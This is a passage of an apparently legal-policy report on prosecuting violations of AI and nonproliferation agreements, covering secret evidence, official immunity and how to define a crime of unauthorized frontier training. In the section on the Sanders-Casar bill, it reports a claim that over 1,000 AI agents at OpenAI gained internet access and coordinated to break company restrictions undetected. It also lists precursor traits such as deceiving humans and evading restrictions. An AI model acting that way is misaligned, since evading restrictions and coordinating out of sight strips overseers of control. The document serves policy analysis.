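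CIPA has made graymail less effective because prosecutors now learn before trial which secrets a case could expose, and judges can exclude the irrelevant ones. CIPA does not help when the secrets are relevant. The defendants with the most relevant secrets are often people who worked with an intelligence agency, and they may also have been deeply involved in the crime.

Prosecutors face a similar problem when they want to use secret evidence themselves. In United States v. Abu Ali (2008), a terrorism case, a federal appeals court held that jurors should not have seen the full text of messages that the defendant had seen only with parts blacked out. It upheld the conviction anyway because the other evidence was strong.

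### Matrix Churchill and the ministers' certificates

In Britain, a minister can sign a certificate claiming public interest immunity for a document, on the ground that releasing it would harm the public interest. The judge reads the document privately and decides whether it must be released. If the trial cannot be fair without the document and the government still refuses to release it, the prosecution has to stop, as the House of Lords confirmed in R v H (2004).

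The best-known failure of this system involved Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry that made computer-controlled lathes. It sold them to Iraq in the late 1980s, and Iraqi factories used them to make munitions. Customs prosecuted three executives, including the managing director, Paul Henderson, for obtaining export licenses by pretending that the machines were for civilian use.

The executives answered that the government had known the truth all along. Four ministers signed certificates to withhold official documents, but the trial judge read the documents and ordered many of them released. These showed that officials had known about the military use. Henderson had been giving MI6 information about Iraq.

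In November 1992, Alan Clark, a former trade minister, testified for the prosecution and conceded under cross-examination that the government had known the machines were unlikely to be for civilian use. He also conceded that an earlier account of his advice to exporters had been "economical with the actualité". The prosecution dropped the case because it could hardly prove that the executives had deceived a government that already knew. A judicial inquiry led by Sir Richard Scott criticized the ministers' certificates in 1996, and the government then stopped claiming immunity for whole classes of documents regardless of their contents.

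If the judge had accepted the certificates without reading the documents, three men might have gone to prison for deceiving officials who had not been deceived. The failure came earlier, when customs brought the case without finding out what the rest of the government knew. The same could happen in a chip case if an intelligence agency had let shipments through to trace the buyers. The Houston defendants also looked for a defense in government files when they sought White House records, but they had no evidence that officials had approved their shipments.

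### Lerch and the missing witnesses

German courts normally require a witness to appear in person so that the defense can ask questions. The government can withhold files and keep officials from testifying, but the judges must then treat the remaining evidence with caution. In 2004, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of Mounir el-Motassadeq for helping the September 11 hijackers because the trial judges had not taken enough account of a key witness's missing testimony. The United States was holding the witness and would not make him available. German courts later convicted Motassadeq again.

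Prosecutors faced the same difficulty with Gotthard Lerch, the German engineer who worked on Libya's centrifuge plant. A German diplomat told Arms Control Today that prosecutors could in principle have used treason law, the War Weapons Control Act or the milder Foreign Trade Act. Switzerland, where Lerch was arrested, extradited him only after Germany agreed to drop the treason charge, according to Time (2011).

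To use the War Weapons Control Act, prosecutors needed proof that Lerch knew what the plant was for. *Time* reports that they dropped the more serious charges partly because the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share information. Malaysia refused to let B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's middleman, travel to Germany. It sent a written statement instead, but the court could not use it because Lerch's lawyers could not question Tahir. South Africa would not send two other associates.

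The Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the Swiss federal criminal court's judgment on the Tinners, reports that Tahir told investigators all the contractors knew their deliveries were for Libya's centrifuge program. This was the point that prosecutors could not prove. Lerch's lawyers would have had many grounds to challenge Tahir's account, because Tahir was in detention without trial when the German proceedings began and had good reason to spread the blame. Lerch's eventual guilty plea covered only export offenses.

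Secrecy also affected the South African case against Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges. According to *Time*, prosecutors asked for help from American experts. The US government insisted on a closed trial, which South African law did not allow, and the two men made plea deals.

### Switzerland destroys the Tinner files

The Swiss government, not a judge, decided how to handle the conflict. Police had seized many computers and papers while investigating Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. The material included nuclear weapon designs that the family had obtained through Khan's network, and records of the Tinners' work for the CIA. The United States pressed Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy it.

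American officials also suggested that a nuclear-armed state could hold the designs and give Swiss prosecutors access to them. The Swiss government never considered this, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. On November 14, 2007, the government secretly ordered the destruction of everything police had seized, because nobody had separated the designs from the rest in time. It knew that prosecutors would probably have to abandon the case as a result. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

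Some copies survived. In December 2008, the prosecutor found a forgotten police report in an archive, with 39 binders of supporting documents. The binders contained 103 pages of weapon designs. The IAEA told Switzerland that a country without nuclear weapons should not in principle possess such papers, but that it mattered why the country had them. An IAEA expert later confirmed that Switzerland could use the designs in a prosecution if their contents stayed secret.

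The government nevertheless decided in June 2009 to destroy the designs and replace them with sheets describing each page. Judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers could read the papers on uranium enrichment and take handwritten notes, but not copy them. The federal criminal court objected that the replacement sheets might not be enough for a proper trial. In July the investigating magistrate, with help from the Bern cantonal police, searched federal police premises and seized a safe thought to contain the keys to the files, but did not get the files themselves. The oversight committee describes the dispute in the Swiss parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010).

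The government argued that the designs could endanger millions of people in the wrong hands. The committee answered that a sovereign state should be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages. It also found no serious security alert in the sixteen months between when the justice ministry learned of the designs and when the government considered the risk. The committee's case is stronger, because the danger from the designs cannot explain why the family's accounts were destroyed.

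Prosecutors still had IAEA reports, an analysis by an expert from the enrichment company Urenco, Tahir's statements and the Tinners' evasive answers. The judges could not give Tahir's statements or the expert's analysis full weight, because neither man had been formally sworn in as a witness or expert. With the CIA records gone, they also could not tell whether the family had sabotaged the Libyan program or helped to expose it. Prosecutors gave the Tinners the benefit of the doubt and did not charge them for anything they did after June 18, 2003.

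The prosecutors told the court that they would have considerable difficulty proving their case at a full trial. The judges thought a conviction was highly uncertain and accepted the plea deal, with penalties up to a quarter lower than the crimes deserved. The deal also kept sensitive evidence out of public view, according to Arms Control Today's *Swiss Indict Family for Nuclear Smuggling*. Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics, also conclude that a full trial would very probably have ended in dismissal or acquittal. Albright and Rietz believe that enough material had resurfaced for a "compelling case", but their institute had assisted the prosecutors, and the prosecutors' own doubts are better evidence.

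A fourth man, an engineer who had designed a control system for 64 centrifuges, fought the charge. He argued that the government had destroyed logs of his chats with Marco Tinner that would have cleared him. The judge refused to end the case on that ground, reasoning that a court should instead count missing evidence in the accused's favor when it reaches its verdict. The engineer won because, as the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014) explains, the charge covered only his work after the Tinners had begun working with the CIA, when they were no longer committing the crime he was accused of assisting.

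### Evidence about a prohibited AI project

Prosecutors enforcing an AI agreement could face all of these problems, plus some that come from the technology.

| Evidence | What a court would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | Proof of who wrote them and that the interception was lawful | The agency may refuse to explain how it got them |
| Chip location data | An engineer to explain the method and its error rate | Locates a chip but not the person who sent it there |
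| Cloud records | A lawful order for the records and an employee to vouch for them | The account may belong to a front company |
| An inspector's findings | Permission for the inspector to testify, and the data behind the findings | Confidentiality promised to the inspected state |

British law generally bars intercepted communications from criminal trials. Even where courts admit them, an agency may prefer to use an intercept only as a lead and let police find the same messages on a suspect's phone. This approach worked in ordinary chip smuggling cases, but it requires a phone that police can seize.

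Location data could be easier to defend in court, because one method depends on simple physics. A server sends a chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds gives:

maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that responds to a server in Hong Kong that quickly cannot be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometers away. Prosecutors would still have to show that the response came from that chip and use sales records to connect it to the accused.

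For cloud records, where the company is based matters more than where the data is stored. American law lets prosecutors demand records that a US provider stores abroad, but a provider owned by the state behind a prohibited AI project would probably refuse to hand them over.

Inspectors are harder to use as witnesses because they usually promise confidentiality to the states they inspect, and their employer often has to waive their immunity before they can testify. The International Criminal Court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, stopped for months in 2008 because prosecutors could not give the defense documents that might have helped it. The UN and others had provided those documents in confidence.

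An inspector may also have been asking a different question from the court's. In the Tinner case, the IAEA had looked at whether Libya was making nuclear weapons and found no sign of it, while the Urenco expert had looked at what the equipment was designed for and concluded it was for weapons. Similarly, an inspector's finding that a data center had hidden a training run would not show which engineers knew about it.

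Baker and colleagues describe verification methods meant to check an AI project without exposing its models, data or code. A device might report only that a training run broke the rules. That could be enough for another government, but a defense lawyer would want to test the calculation behind the report. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested, which the lawyer could also use to challenge the report.

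States could settle some of these problems when they write the agreement. They could require inspectors to keep the original data under seal until any trial is over, and let a security-cleared defense expert rerun the analysis. They could name technical witnesses in advance, waive their immunity and allow them to testify by video under cross-examination. They could also require intelligence agencies to tell prosecutors, before charges are filed, whether a suspect had worked for them.

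The agreement would also need a rule for evidence that is itself dangerous, such as a stolen copy of a prohibited model. A neutral custodian could hold the file, much as the United States suggested for the Tinner designs. Prosecutors could then identify it in open court by its hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

All these rules may lead states to show inspectors less, because the findings could send their own engineers to prison. An agreement might have to limit courts to data about chip sales and locations, and reserve what inspectors see inside a laboratory for dealings between governments. Prosecutors could still pursue smugglers, but they would lose much of the evidence against the people who ran a prohibited project.

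## Are the staff of a state program immune from prosecution?

International law usually protects the staff of a state program from prosecution in foreign criminal courts for official work in their own country, because they are acting for the state. The exceptions that lawyers have proposed do not cover building weapons or AI systems. State-owned companies, contractors and agents working abroad have weaker protection, and a state can waive this immunity by treaty.

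Immunity stops a foreign court from hearing a case against a state program's engineer. It does not make the conduct lawful, and the engineer's own country can still prosecute.

### Two kinds of immunity

Personal immunity protects a few top officeholders from all foreign prosecution while they are in office. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's Arrest Warrant judgment of 2002. A Belgian judge had issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the Congolese foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. Yerodia had made the speeches before becoming foreign minister, but the court still ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. It reasoned that arrest would prevent a minister from doing the job, whatever the charge and whenever the act took place.

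Functional immunity covers official acts by anyone acting for the state, and it continues after the person leaves the job. According to *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, a chapter in the 2025 report of the International Law Commission (a UN body of legal experts), this immunity depends on the nature of the act, not the person's rank. The chapter defines an official as anyone "who represents the State or who exercises State functions", which could include a junior engineer in a government laboratory. Fife (2026), the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, reports in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* that the committee discussed whether this definition was too broad. It considered requiring both representation and state functions, which might have excluded most technicians, but kept the "or".

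| Person | Likely protection abroad | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister who approved a banned project | All acts, including private ones | On leaving office, except for official acts |
| Science minister on an official visit | Criminal proceedings in the host country | After the visit, except for official acts |
| Accredited diplomat who buys chips | The host country's criminal courts | After the posting, except for official acts |
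| Government engineer at a conference | Official acts only | Does not end |

The science minister has no personal immunity under the Commission's draft, which reserves it for heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. But other ministers can have immunity during official visits, as British and American courts recognized for Bo Xilai when he was China's commerce minister.

### Crimes that remove functional immunity

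The International Law Commission has also drafted an exception to functional immunity. Its *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2025) lists nine crimes to which this immunity "shall not apply": genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The last three were added to an earlier list of six. The Commission renumbered the exception from draft Article 7 to draft Article 6 in May 2026. Fife reported only technical changes to the article that year.

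The Commission normally works by consensus but had to vote on this article. On April 28, 2026, 23 members voted for it, four voted against and three abstained, according to Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the Commission adopted all 17 articles on May 15 and its final report on July 30. The articles do not bind states, but they could become the basis of a treaty, or courts could cite them as evidence of customary law.

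Many governments dispute that they reflect customary law. The Commission's Russian member counted 54 delegations that addressed the article at the UN General Assembly. Eight said it stated existing law and 15 said it did not. Fedorov and his coauthors, who report this count, were that member's assistants, but even a count by a supporter of the article would probably show deep disagreement. The Indian member argued that many of the court cases cited in support had other explanations, such as the consent of the official's own state. The Nicaraguan member feared politically motivated prosecutions of officials from developing countries.

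Hua Deng, a Chinese law professor, further objects in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) that most states have never prosecuted a foreign official for these crimes, and that some may have held back because they believed the official was immune. Claudio Grossman Guiloff, who led the Commission's work, answered that state practice is scarce because the crimes are exceptional and few states have had occasion to prosecute them. Both explanations are plausible, and the absence of prosecutions does not show which is right.

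The list includes neither weapons development nor any AI offense. An official who used an AI system to commit genocide could lose immunity, but one who only ordered the training run would keep it. Adding an AI offense would be difficult. Deng notes that in 2022 the Commission left out crimes such as terrorism and piracy, mostly because it saw them as transnational crimes rather than crimes under international law in the strict sense. It would probably leave out a new treaty offense of unauthorized training for the same reason.

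An early proposal also listed corruption as an exception to immunity, according to the International Law Commission. It would have helped prosecutors pursue officials who took bribes from chip smugglers, but the Commission dropped it. Prosecutors may still be able to argue that taking a bribe is not an official act. The University of Birmingham's *Crime and Capacity in the ILC's work on State officials' immunity* quotes the Commission's commentary, which generally excludes acts that officials perform "purely for their own benefit".

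### Halkbank and the limits of state ownership

American courts have been less willing to grant immunity to state-owned companies. In October 2019, federal prosecutors charged Halkbank, a bank mostly owned by the Turkish government, with helping Iran evade US sanctions. They alleged that it had helped Iran transfer about $20 billion in restricted funds, partly by disguising transactions as purchases of food and medicine.

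Halkbank argued that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protected it. In Türkiye Halk Bankası A.Ş. v. United States (2023), seven Supreme Court justices held that the act applies only to civil cases and so gives no protection from prosecution. The other two thought it also applies to criminal cases, but would still have let this one continue under the act's exception for commercial activity. The Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether the older, judge-made common law protected the bank.

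In October 2024, the appeals court ruled that the common law did not shield the state-owned corporation from prosecution. The judges deferred to the executive branch's decision to prosecute because they found it consistent with the common law, which had never given such corporations absolute immunity from prosecution for their commercial activities. The Supreme Court, which had already heard the case once, declined in October 2025 to hear it again.

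The government then gave up the case for diplomatic reasons. In March 2026 it offered a deferred prosecution agreement that barred Halkbank from transactions benefiting Iran and required a compliance monitor, according to Banking Dive. The Justice Department cited Turkey's help negotiating a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of hostages. *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Judge Richard Berman questioned the deal at a hearing two days after prosecutors filed it. He later approved it. The bank paid no penalty and admitted no guilt. Christensen (2026) describes the alarm among victims of Iranian terrorism.

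The monitor found no violations, and Berman dismissed the charges on June 17, according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026). Prosecutors had asked him to dismiss them permanently (Willkie, *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank*, 2026).

Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager at the bank, fared worse than the bank itself. American agents arrested him during a business trip to New York in 2017. A jury convicted him the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison. After he returned to Turkey, the government made him head of the Istanbul stock exchange.

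The ruling weakens the claim to immunity of a state-owned AI company that buys smuggled chips. Private companies buy chips too, so a court would probably treat the purchase as commercial even if the chips were for a secret government project. In a 1992 civil case, the Supreme Court gave a government's purchase of bullets as an example of commercial activity, because the purpose of the purchase does not matter. Training a model is also something that private companies do. But a laboratory inside a defense ministry would have a stronger claim than a separate company, because it is closer to being the state itself.

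The outcome of the Halkbank case is more encouraging for such a company. The bank lost its immunity argument but escaped punishment because Turkey had something the American government wanted. A country with a major AI program would usually have at least as much to offer.

### Contractors

A private contractor is not owned by the state, so it can claim immunity only on the basis of its work for the state. When WhatsApp sued the Israeli company NSO Group for hacking users' phones with its spyware, NSO claimed immunity on the grounds that it had acted for foreign governments. In 2021, a US federal appeals court rejected the claim because a private company is not a foreign state or part of one. That was a civil case about a company, so it does not settle whether an individual contractor can claim functional immunity in a criminal court.

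Under the Commission's definition, the contractor would have to show that he or she exercised state functions. An engineer on contract who runs a ministry's cluster under daily instructions could reasonably argue this. A broker who sells the ministry chips at a profit has a weak argument, because selling goods to a government is ordinary trade. Being paid should not decide the matter, since government employees are paid too.

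An American court would also consider the executive branch's view on whether the contractor is immune. When Manuel Noriega, Panama's former military ruler, claimed immunity from drug charges, an appeals court gave weight to the US government's decision to capture and prosecute him. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to an engineer indicted by the Justice Department.

### Acts on another state's soil

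Functional immunity is weakest when foreign agents commit a crime inside the country that wants to try them. In 1985, French intelligence agents bombed the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. France admitted that the agents had acted on orders. New Zealand nevertheless prosecuted the two it had caught, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and were each sentenced to ten years in prison. After France put pressure on New Zealand's trade, the two governments accepted a UN settlement that moved the agents to a French military base in the Pacific. Both were back in France within three years.

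A British court took a similar view in 2011, when it allowed the surrender to Germany of Khurts Bat, a Mongolian security official accused of helping to kidnap a man and take him through Germany. The court held that functional immunity did not protect Bat from a German trial for a crime on German soil. The Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun was tried and convicted despite his government job.

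The Commission's list does not mention such crimes. According to an International Law Commission debate record, Grossman Guiloff agreed that the commentary should clarify that immunity does not cover crimes that foreign officials commit on the prosecuting state's territory. Some members thought the Commission had not examined the question enough.

A government buyer who travels to Malaysia and bribes a warehouse manager there could therefore be tried in Malaysia with little protection. The law is less clear if an engineer in Beijing runs a banned training job on rented servers in Malaysia. Malaysia could argue that the crime happened on its territory because the computing did, while China could answer that its official acted only in China. An agreement could settle this in advance by treating the location of the chips as the location of the crime.

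### "The ministry told me to"

An engineer without immunity can still argue at trial that the government ordered the work, a defense called superior orders. In 1921, a German court acquitted a submarine commander who had sunk a British hospital ship on naval orders he believed were lawful. Six weeks later, it convicted two officers who had helped attack the lifeboats of another hospital ship, because anyone would have known that their commander's order was illegal.

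The Allies rejected the defense when they wrote the Nuremberg Charter in 1945. Under Article 8, an order from a government or superior could reduce the sentence but did not remove responsibility. The Rome Statute of 1998 partly restored the defense. Under Article 33, the accused must satisfy three conditions:

- They had a legal obligation to obey the order.
- They did not know that it was unlawful.
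- The order was not "manifestly unlawful", meaning that its illegality was not obvious.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Article 33 applies only at the International Criminal Court, which cannot try anyone for training an AI model, but legislatures could use the same test in their own laws.

Suppose a ministry tells an engineer to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and the law forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft treaty would. The order's legality depends on the amount of text:

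2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, below the limit

3 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, above the limit

An engineer would have to know the limit and do the calculation to recognize the second order as criminal, so it is probably not manifestly unlawful. An order to falsify the training logs or hide chips from inspectors is more likely to be, because someone running an honest project would have no reason to give it.

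The engineer could still fail the other two conditions. An employment contract may not create a legal obligation to obey, especially if the engineer can resign. A soldier or someone bound by a national security law would have a better argument. What the engineer knew would depend on their role. The head of the project would almost certainly know about the limit, while a junior programmer might have seen only a small part of the run and a memo from the ministry's lawyers saying everything was legal.

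The Rome test would therefore excuse some junior staff but few managers, which seems fair. But a ministry can protect its staff by keeping them ignorant and issuing reassuring memos. The Nuremberg rule, which the Harvard Sussex draft on biological and chemical weapons also adopted, prevents this, but courts applying it could convict people who had no good way of knowing that they were breaking the law. An engineer who obeyed because of threats to their family could plead duress under either rule.

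### The case for and against immunity

Functional immunity keeps criminal courts out of disputes between governments. If one country could jail another's engineers for obeying their own government, the other could do the same. China might pass a law against American military AI and arrest visiting staff from American laboratories. Judges would also have to decide whether a foreign government's program was legitimate, which they are poorly placed to do. China's detention of two Canadians after Meng Wanzhou's arrest shows how quickly such disputes can spread to uninvolved people.

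Immunity protects the people a ban on dangerous AI training most needs to cover, because a state's own staff may be the only people able to run its largest projects. If courts can punish brokers but not officials, a government can also shield the people doing sensitive work by moving it from contractors into a ministry.

In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, however, the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs takes responsibility for any wrongful act involved. To free an arrested engineer, a government might have to admit that a secret training run was its own. Other states could then treat the admission as evidence of a breach and impose sanctions. Fife reports that the Commission's drafting committee considered a rule based on this judgment but left it out because the legal questions were unsettled.

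This makes immunity more tolerable for an open project than for a secret one, since a government that has already announced its project loses nothing by admitting to it. The case for removing immunity is strong if states believe that a forbidden model could kill millions of people, but they would have to remove it for their own staff as well.

### Writing a waiver into a treaty

Immunity belongs to the state, so a state can waive it. The best precedent for waiving it by treaty is the case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, whom British police arrested in 1998 at Spain's request. The UN Convention against Torture requires its members to extradite or prosecute torturers, and defines torture as an act involving a public official. The House of Lords held in 1999 that Pinochet had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. Otherwise,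 immunity would have protected almost everyone who could commit the crime that the treaty created.

One judge, Lord Goff, dissented because the convention never mentions giving up immunity. An AI treaty would be even easier to challenge on this ground, because private companies can also train banned models and the treaty would still have a purpose if officials were immune. It should therefore include an express waiver, for example:

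> For the offenses in this agreement, each party waives the functional immunity of its current and former officials, employees and contractors before the criminal courts of every other party. The waiver continues to apply to acts committed before a party withdraws.

The first sentence covers people who have left their jobs and avoids arguments over whether a contractor counts as an official. The second stops a government from protecting its staff from prosecution by leaving the treaty after an arrest. The Commission's draft articles are compatible with such a clause. They require a waiver to be express and in writing and do not allow a state to revoke it. Fife explains that the drafting committee avoided wording that might have limited waivers to specific cases.

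The clause would not affect a serving prime minister's personal immunity or a diplomat's protection, and it would not bind countries outside the treaty. Governments would probably also want safeguards against abuse, such as those in the Commission's draft. Under that draft, the prosecuting state must notify the official's state immediately after taking the official into custody, and it can transfer the case to that state's courts. If those courts do not genuinely pursue the case, the prosecuting state may resume its own.

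Even with these safeguards, many governments would refuse to waive immunity. The nuclear terrorism convention exempts some official military activities, and Fedorov and his coauthors note that Russia has signed bilateral treaties reaffirming functional immunity. Governments might be more willing to accept a narrower waiver that covers only people who deceive inspectors or buy chips illegally in another member's territory, where immunity is already weak. States could also let officials testify in a smuggler's trial without exposing them to prosecution.

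## How should a crime of unauthorized frontier AI training be written?

The law should forbid training a model past a fixed number of operations without a license, and punish those who knew both the size of the run and that it was unlicensed. The main American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, would go much further by also banning any system with certain dangerous traits. Its sponsors say today's models already have some of these traits.

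### What American law already punishes

No American law makes it a crime to train a model simply because it is large. BIS came close to regulating models by size in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

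The Commerce Department has since used export controls against particular models. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as part of a licensing system in practice. A company that willfully defied such an order could presumably face the usual criminal penalties for export violations. But the order applied to models Anthropic had already trained, so it could not have prevented their training.

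State AI safety laws rely on civil fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53 imposes similar duties. Neither law limits the size of the models a developer can train.

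### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

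The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, Stan reports. A model that only equaled human accountants, translators and programmers might have met the September 3 definition but would not meet the bill's. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the bill adds the destruction of humanity.

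The bill's ban on "precursor" traits is much broader. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's list includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the six, and it counts use solely within a company as deployment.

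Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo describes as forced shutdown and legal dissolution.

### The case for the bill and against it

The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of their systems and will not stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that gained internet access and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if safeguards fell behind, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

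That criticism is now partly out of date. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), some AI company employees support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, but it "faces long odds" in Congress.

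Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If so, companies would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect, and outside testers who hold a copy of a model might be too. The sponsors could answer that the bill is meant to stop such systems, but Casar also said that it would not pause all AI, and praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Many of the models most useful for medical research would probably have at least one of the banned traits.

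In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A skinny bill would need a definition that excludes a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code.

### Other proposals

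British legislators are considering a similar crime. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears that AI will escape human control. The British one is a private member's bill from the MP Alex Sobel, so the government is not sponsoring it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill defines superintelligence by capability, controls its precursors and creates offenses punishable by fines or prison.

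The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also restrict research. Article VIII covers work on more capable or efficient AI, on training spread across computers in different places, and on better AI chips. Article IX would require an agency in each country to explain the restrictions to researchers, impose penalties that are proportionate but strong enough to deter, and provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident.

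A better algorithm can make a dangerous model possible below a compute limit. These articles address that weakness, but they would be hard to turn into a crime. A researcher often cannot know in advance whether an idea will make training more efficient, and much useful work on ordinary software has that effect incidentally. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also allows later decisions to change which activities count as dangerous. Governments can work with a changing list, but a criminal court needs to know what the list contained on the day of the alleged offense.

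Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research with many Chinese institutions. It borrowed its 20-year maximum sentence from export control law. Critics pointed out that downloading a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek might count as an illegal import. Prosecutors could prove a model's origin more easily than its danger, but the bill would not have limited what an American company could train on its own. Another Hawley bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI.

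### What the weapons statutes offer as models

American law already makes it a crime to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some of these statutes ban named objects, while others depend on what the accused intended to use an object for.

| Weapon | Forbidden conduct | What makes it criminal | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Knowingly helping to develop, make or possess one | The object, unless the government authorized the work | 25 years to life |
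| Smallpox virus | Knowingly making, acquiring or possessing it | The object, unless the health secretary authorized the work | 25 years to life |
| Biological weapon | Knowingly developing or possessing an agent for use as a weapon | The purpose | Up to life |
| Chemical weapon | Knowingly making, possessing or using a toxic chemical | The lack of a peaceful or other permitted purpose | Any number of years; life or death if someone dies |

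A law against unauthorized frontier AI training could combine a measurable limit with a license, as the smallpox law does. That law covers a virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative that contains more than 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence. Scientists can check that figure in a laboratory, and someone with official permission commits no crime. The smallpox law is a better template than a test of purpose, which would not work for AI training because almost everyone who trains a large model has a peaceful purpose.

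The September bill's 20-year maximum sentence matches the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons program. It is lower than the 25-year minimum for unlawfully building a nuclear weapon, although the bill's sponsors say it is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Bond v. United States shows the risk of an overly broad definition. The chemical weapons law defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Carol Anne Bond received a six-year sentence, although her victim suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, Chief Justice John Roberts observed that on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

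The list of precursor traits in S. 5493 has the same defect. A poker program deceives humans, and many ordinary programs modify their own functions. A court could narrow the law by deciding that Congress meant only dangerous deception. But Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the three justices who would have ruled for Bond on constitutional grounds, objected to that kind of narrowing. He thought the chemical weapons law plainly covered her conduct, and that people should not have to weigh every circumstance to find out whether they are committing a felony. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the limits into the statute.

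### Size or capability?

A crime defined by a model's capabilities targets the danger directly, but developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. Someone could therefore start a lawful project and own an illegal system three months later. Testers also disagree about results, and a model may perform much better when someone gives it new tools, so each side at trial would have an expert to dispute what the model can do.

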